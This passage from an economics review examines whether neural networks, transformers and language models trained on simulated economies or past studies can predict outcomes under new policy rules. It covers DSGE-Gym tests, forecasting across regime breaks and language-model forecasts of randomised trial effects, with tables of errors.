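Further tests supported this explanation. Andrews and colleagues could predict much of the variation in the forest's disadvantage from the lotteries, without using data on how people had valued them. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training sample. When the forest was trained on one of the three samples in which that prize never varied, its error was typically about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times when it was trained on any other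 sample.

#### What this means for a change in policy

The lottery results suggest that a correct structure helps most when a policy moves inputs outside the range of the earlier data. A model of how passengers weigh the bus against other ways to travel could help the city forecast ridership at a $3.00 fare. It would not have this advantage if passengers' tastes changed and they began to respond differently to the old fares.

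Whether a policy changes the inputs or the mechanism depends on how the analyst describes it. In a model that includes family income and the child's potential wage but not the subsidy, PROGRESA appears to change the mechanism, because attendance rises while the inputs stay the same. Todd and Wolpin assumed that the subsidy acts like higher income and a lower wage, so they could treat it as a change in the inputs. Many families in the data already had such incomes and wages, so the model could often rely on observed behaviour. Economic theory supplied the assumption about which inputs the policy changes, but the resulting forecasts of its effect on boys may still have been quite inaccurate.

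A model can also combine theory with a flexible algorithm. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* trains a neural network first on data simulated from a structural model and then on real data. This network did substantially better at pricing financial options than either a structural model or a network trained only on real data.

Andrews and colleagues caution that their guarantee would probably not hold for data from before and after a policy change, because the two periods are unlikely to resemble random draws from the same population. It could apply to a large collection of policy changes, such as PROGRESA and TAYSSIR, each with a forecast made beforehand and the outcome measured afterwards.

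## Can training on many policy regimes replace explicit constraints?

The structural models in the Mexican and Moroccan tests depended on a theory of how families respond to a payment. A flexible algorithm trained on data from hundreds of policy regimes might not need such a theory, because it could learn from the data how outcomes vary with the policy. Few governments have records of that many regimes, so researchers simulate economies under many rules or use large language models, whose training text describes the results of many earlier studies.

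### A new spending rule in a simulated economy

Wenli Xu's DSGE-Gym, the subject of *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, is a set of simulated economies for testing whether a model trained under one policy rule can predict under another. In the simplest economy, households decide each quarter how much to work, consume and save, taking future quarters into account. The simulator tracks 11 variables, including output, wages and capital. Random shocks affect productivity and government spending, g, which follows the rule

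log g_t = (1 − ρ) log ḡ + ρ log g_{t−1} + 0.01 ε_t

Here ḡ is the usual level of spending, ρ is the share of any deviation that carries over to the next quarter, and ε is a random shock. Under the original rule, ḡ is 0.20, about a fifth of output, and ρ is 0.9.

Xu simulated 5,000 quarters under this rule and trained five models to predict the next quarter from the current one. They ranged from a linear regression to a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The models also received the next quarter's shocks, so none of their error came from unpredictable shocks.

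One test used 1,000 quarters with shocks five times the normal size, and another used 1,000 quarters under a new rule, with ḡ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.97. Under the original rule, spending stays between 0.19 and 0.21 in about 95% of quarters, so the new level of 0.25 is far outside the range of the training data.

Xu then trained the same models on a broader set of 5,000 quarters. In 3,000 of these, shocks were between one and five times their normal size, and the other 2,000 came from four different spending rules. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the original training data.

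| Model | New rule, narrow training | New rule, broad training | Large shocks, narrow training | Large shocks, broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.690 | 0.021 | 0.254 | 0.407 |
| Plain neural network | 1.177 | 0.064 | 0.379 | 0.393 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 2.778 | 0.109 | 3.436 | 1.404 |
| Transformer | 2.913 | 0.297 | 3.824 | 1.498 |
| Transformer with an extra training task | 2.393 | 0.276 | 3.312 | 2.002 |

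After narrow training, the models' errors were about 0.004 to 0.08 under the original rule. The transformer's error rose to 2.913 under the new rule, and broad training reduced that by 90% to 0.297. Both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the broad set's greater variety. But linear regression did better than the transformer in every comparison, and after broad training its error under the new rule was one-fourteenth of the transformer's.

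### When does a learned model survive a new rule?

The paper gives a condition under which a model trained in one regime would still work in another. Suppose the policy rule affects the economy only through the action it prescribes:

next state = G(current state, action, shock)

A model that has learned G can predict outcomes under a new rule if the analyst enters the new action. If a model has learned only how one state follows another, its error is the difference between G's outputs for the new and old actions.

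The amount of capital meets this condition. Each quarter it equals 97.5% of the previous quarter's capital plus new investment, whatever the government does.

Consumption does not meet this condition. Half of a rise in government spending fades within about seven quarters under the original rule and about 23 under the new one. Households that expect high government spending to last also expect to have less left to consume for years, so they cut back more today. Consumption can therefore differ between the two regimes even if capital, productivity and current government spending are the same.

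The paper accepts that plugging in the new action is not enough to predict variables like this one, which depend on expectations. As Lucas's argument implies, an analyst has to solve the households' problem again under the new rule.

### Why some new rules caused little error

Xu repeated the experiment in seven other simulated economies. The table shows the transformer's error under each new rule.

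| New rule | Narrow training | Broad training |
|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.913 | 0.297 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.230 | 0.146 |
| A carbon tax | 6.912 | 0.308 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.114 | 0.297 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.194 | 0.140 |
| Taxes react more strongly to public debt and spending | 0.280 | 0.175 |
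| Central banks also react to the exchange rate | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| Stronger reaction to inflation, in a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank | 0.156 | 0.251 |

The first four rules moved the economy to states absent from the narrow training data. Cheaper entry, for example, raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units. The other four kept the economy near its usual state. A central bank that reacts more strongly to inflation keeps inflation closer to the target, so quarters under the new rule resemble calm quarters under the old one.

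People in these last four economies also looked ahead, so the new rules could change their behaviour in the way Lucas described. Yet the narrowly trained transformer's error never exceeded 0.28. This suggests that the very large errors came mostly from extrapolation rather than from changed expectations. In Rudebusch's simulations, too, realistic changes in monetary policy shifted the coefficients only slightly. However, DSGE-Gym measures errors relative to how much the economy varied under the original rule, so a new rule that makes the economy vary less also makes errors look smaller.

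Broad training sometimes made the transformer less accurate. Its error rose in the 230-variable model, probably because the network was too small to learn so many different conditions. In the economy where firms can enter cheaply, its error after large shocks rose from 3.9 to 5.2.

### Were the tested rules really new?

The broad training data included the spending rule that Xu used in the test. The fall from 2.913 to 0.297 therefore shows that a transformer can predict a regime after training on simulated data from it, but not that it can predict a regime absent from its training data. Xu acknowledges this. The paper's software includes a version of the test that withholds one regime from training, but Xu reports no results from it. Xu also does not compare the simulator with an equally varied source of data that involves no economic theory.

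A government usually knows the rule it plans to adopt, so it could simulate that rule and add the results to the training data. But its forecast would then depend on the simulator being right. In DSGE-Gym the simulator is necessarily right, because it also produces the test data. If the bus city's simulator assumed that passengers never switch to cycling, a network could train on thousands of simulated fares and still fail to predict a collapse in ridership above $2.50.

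Even a small simplification of the correct theory can make its predictions less accurate than a plain neural network's. Xu also tested a linearised version of the structural model, which replaces every curve with a straight line that is accurate near the economy's usual state. After shocks five times the normal size, its error was about 0.80, compared with about 0.37 for the network. Penalising the network during training for violating some of the theory's equations didn't help. Those equations describe relationships within a quarter, which the network already satisfied on its training data, and they leave out how expectations about the future affect today's choices.

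arpitrage and Imas, in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, did test settings that were absent from training. They trained a transformer on simulated data from a standard model of output, inflation and interest rates, and then changed the model's parameters. The transformer followed the new economy closely for 50 periods, although it underestimated the largest swings. It did less well at tracing the effect of a single shock. The initial direction was usually right, but the predicted effect then oscillated too much and sometimes changed sign. A central bank could therefore get a good forecast of a rate rise's first effect and a misleading one of what follows.

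This transformer received the new parameter values as inputs, which fully described the new regime in the simulator. No such description exists for a real economy. In a follow-up experiment without these inputs, a transformer still forecast better than a Kalman filter, but arpitrage and Imas did not report how well it traced the effects of shocks.

Researchers who train on several regimes also have to choose how much data to include from each. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, gives a simple formula for two regimes, calm and crisis:

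future error − training error = (future share of crises − share in training) × (error in crises − error in calm periods)

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of calm cases and 25% of crisis cases. If crises make up 10% of the training data but 40% of future cases, its error rate will rise by 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points. Poudel found in 25 years of stock-market data that a penalty calculated from the actual future share of crises closely tracked how much worse models did after training. An estimate based only on the training data did not, because it could not predict when crises would come.

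### Adapting to a break without retraining

A network can also adapt to a new regime through *in-context learning*, in which it uses recent observations in its input without changing its weights. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with sequences in which one linear relationship between inputs and outcome suddenly replaces another.

If the date of the break is unknown, the best forecast is an average of the forecasts for each possible date, weighted by the probability of that date. Suppose ridership falls in the bus city, and the cause seems to have begun on either Monday or Wednesday. The records since Monday imply 80 thousand trips tomorrow, and those since Wednesday imply 74 thousand. If the data make Wednesday three times as likely as Monday, the forecast is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 74 = 75.5 thousand.

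Dudley and colleagues prove that, for any margin of error, some transformer can match this kind of average to within that margin. Their construction keeps running totals of the data and subtracts the total up to each possible break date, leaving the total for the observations since then. It needs more components when there are more possible dates, and far fewer when the date is known. The proof covers a single break between linear relationships, with normally distributed noise and limits on the size of the data. It does not show that training will produce such a transformer.

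To see what training does find, they trained transformers on sequences of 30 observations, with breaks at random points between the 10th and 20th. They tested them on 5,000 sequences with a break after the 12th observation. Every version's error jumped at the break:

- A transformer that received the date in advance returned to roughly its error at the start of the sequence, when it had no data.
- A transformer that received the date only afterwards made an error almost ten times as large on the first new observation, then caught up immediately.
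- Transformers that never received the exact date made the same large error and needed several more observations to recover.

Knowing the date of the break helps because the transformer can stop relying on older observations. But it can't infer the new relationship from the date, so it can't predict accurately until it has observations from after the break. The French electricity models had the same limitation.

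In one variant, the new coefficients were always close to the old ones with their signs reversed. The transformer learned this pattern and used the old data to predict the new relationship almost as well as a statistical method designed for that pattern. In this case, training on many breaks replaced an explicit constraint. But the learned pattern helps only if the next break follows it too, and real policy changes rarely share such a consistent pattern.

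Dudley and colleagues also tested a pretrained forecasting network on disease data from Thailand between 1980 and 2021. The network received examples of other policy changes and an indicator of whether each change should raise or lower cases. Adding how far each observation was from the policy change as an input reduced the error of forecasts made shortly before the change by about 25%. The direction of the effect still came from outside the network, much like the sign constraints in the Bank of England's model. In a separate test, adding the timing of US Federal Reserve announcements improved next-day forecasts of interest rates and share prices.

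### A forecaster trained on real and simulated history

Macroeconomists have only a few hundred quarters of data, which is too little to train most transformers. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2026) supplemented real US data with simulations from a standard structural model. They estimated the model on data from 1947 to 1959, then used it to simulate 10,000 histories of 1,000 quarters each, with different plausible parameter values.

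They trained a small transformer for each of seven economic series, using the simulations and 231 real quarters from 1960 to 2017. At each training step, 10% of the examples were real and 90% simulated. They expected the few real quarters to have little effect if used only for fine-tuning after training on the simulations.

The transformers divided each outcome into ten ranges and gave each range a probability. Chib and colleagues compared them with a vector autoregression that used the previous four quarters of all seven series. The test covered 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025, including the pandemic and the surge in inflation. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the range that occurred, compared with 10% for guessing.

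| Series | Correct range, autoregression (%) | Correct range, transformer (%) | Typical probability, autoregression (%) | Typical probability, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 6.5 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| Consumption growth | 16.1 | 19.4 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Investment growth | 16.1 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| Wage growth | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Hours worked | 80.6 | 80.6 | 63.1 | 49.9 |
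| Inflation | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.5 | 13.4 |
| Interest rate | 48.4 | 71.0 | 20.4 | 41.9 |

The clearest improvement was for the interest rate, where the transformer was right in 22 quarters and the autoregression in 15. For output growth, the difference was only two quarters, with the transformer right in four and the autoregression in two. The transformer gave higher probabilities to the actual outcomes in five of the seven series, but for output and consumption growth it was barely better than guessing. The autoregression did worse than guessing on four series, probably because it gave very low probabilities to some extreme outcomes during the pandemic.

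When Chib and colleagues reversed the mix to 90% real data, the transformer's forecasts worsened for most series. For the interest rate, its share of correct forecasts fell from 71.0% to 58.1%. The simulations therefore seem to help, but the comparison doesn't test the structural model by itself. It also doesn't test a specific change of policy.

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, kept more of the theory. They trained a model of household decisions on survey data but used economic equations to calculate how those decisions affect the whole economy, because this is still difficult to learn from data alone. Their one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual levels, but sudden turns such as the one in 2020 were harder to predict.

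### Language models that predict the results of trials

Language models can draw on a much wider range of policies than any one simulator covers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between its predictions and 476 actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. But correlation does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A model that predicted exactly twice every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

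Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, measured the size of the errors by giving language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asking for a numerical forecast of each effect. Almost all the studies were randomised trials. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. The table covers 862 questions from the 21 papers released from May onwards. In the table, effects are in standard deviations of the outcome, and each paper has equal weight.

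| Forecast | Model's knowledge or training data ends | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | – | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |

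GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on a test where students' scores have a standard deviation of 100. Part of the measured error comes from sampling noise in the trials. The models also gave useful estimates of their uncertainty. For all but GPT-5.1, the 80% intervals contained 75% to 83% of the reported effects.

Vivalt took several steps to prevent the models from recalling results. The models had no internet access while forecasting, and Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports. The models also had to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none in the 39 papers that passed the initial screening, but did flag some in papers Vivalt had already excluded. Every model still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed the most accurately predicted papers, the ones most likely to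 reflect recall.

The dates in the table are further evidence that the models weren't recalling the results. Opus 4.6 did about as well as models with later cut-offs, even though its training data ended at least eight months before these results appeared.

Outcomes in this sample may be easier to forecast than those in a typical policy question. The sample includes only studies with detailed plans and results that match them closely, and forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer.

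#### Two vaccination trials

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) obtained much less encouraging results from older and smaller models. They asked GPT-4o and four open models to predict whether each participant in two trials would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The trial in Sweden tested a payment of 200 kronor and four other treatments, and the trial in rural Ghana tested two cash payments and a health message.

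Without data from the trial itself, the models' predictions of vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. Four models fine-tuned on related studies predicted that the Swedish payment would change the vaccination rate by 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, while the actual effect was 4.7 points.

Batistoni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a pilot sample consisting of a fifth of each trial. The predicted vaccination rates became accurate, but the predicted effects were not clearly better than forecasts made without a language model. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted effects.

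| Forecast | Sweden (points) | Ghana (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models fine-tuned on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Chance variation in the trial results alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 points in Ghana, so the two trials can't show whether the models had learned anything about the effects. Vivalt's much larger sample can detect an average advantage that a single trial could not.

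The fine-tuned models did predict individual behaviour to some extent. In Sweden, they reduced the squared error of predictions about who would get vaccinated by 15% to 17%, but a simple regression on answers to four questions about vaccine attitudes did equally well. As in PROGRESA, a model can predict behaviour but be wrong about how the policy changes it.

GPT-4o's forecast for Sweden also shows why recall is difficult to rule out. Without any fine-tuning, it predicted that the payment would raise vaccination by 4.2 percentage points. This is closer to the published estimate for the full trial than to the 4.7-point increase in the part of the data that Batistoni and colleagues used for testing. GPT-4o's training ended after the trial was published, so it may have learned the result. But exposure doesn't guarantee recall. Another model, OLMo 2, had the Swedish trial in its training data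 and still failed to reproduce the effects.

### Knowledge of mechanisms or recall of similar cases?

Vivalt's controls make it unlikely that the models had been trained on most of the results, but the models could still have relied on similar trials. Many new studies of cash transfers or tutoring resemble earlier ones, so averaging the results of the most similar earlier studies might predict the new results well. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues found that training on past experiments improved predictions for studies absent from the training data. That improvement could come from similar cases in the training data or from a better representation of how people respond.

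Vivalt's benchmark of the average effect doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it combines papers on unrelated interventions. In an older collection of development studies, Vivalt predicted each study's result from other studies of the same intervention and outcome. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, compared with 0.053 for GPT-6 Astra, but the two sets of studies are too different for a direct comparison.

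The Ghanaian trial shows more directly what models learn. In the pilot villages, the lower cash payment appeared to raise vaccination by 22.4 points. Models fine-tuned only on the pilot predicted similar effects in those villages, but a rise of only 1.8 to 6.6 points for people in other villages. They had linked the effect much more to the names of the pilot villages than to the description of the payment.

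A forecaster also needs more than trial results to predict what happens when a whole country adopts a policy, because most trials change the policy for few people, while wages, prices and other people's expectations stay roughly the same. Todd and Wolpin's calculations for Mexico showed how a rise in children's wages could reduce the benefit of a school subsidy. A language model could predict every school subsidy trial correctly and still miss this effect.

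Researchers could test whether a model has learned mechanisms by using pairs of policies that look similar but should have different effects, such as a payment for attending school and the same payment without conditions. A model that relied on surface similarity would give nearly the same forecast for both. The trials would have to be new, because a language model could reproduce a well-known result from its training data, such as the rise in lateness after day-care centres in Haifa introduced a fine.
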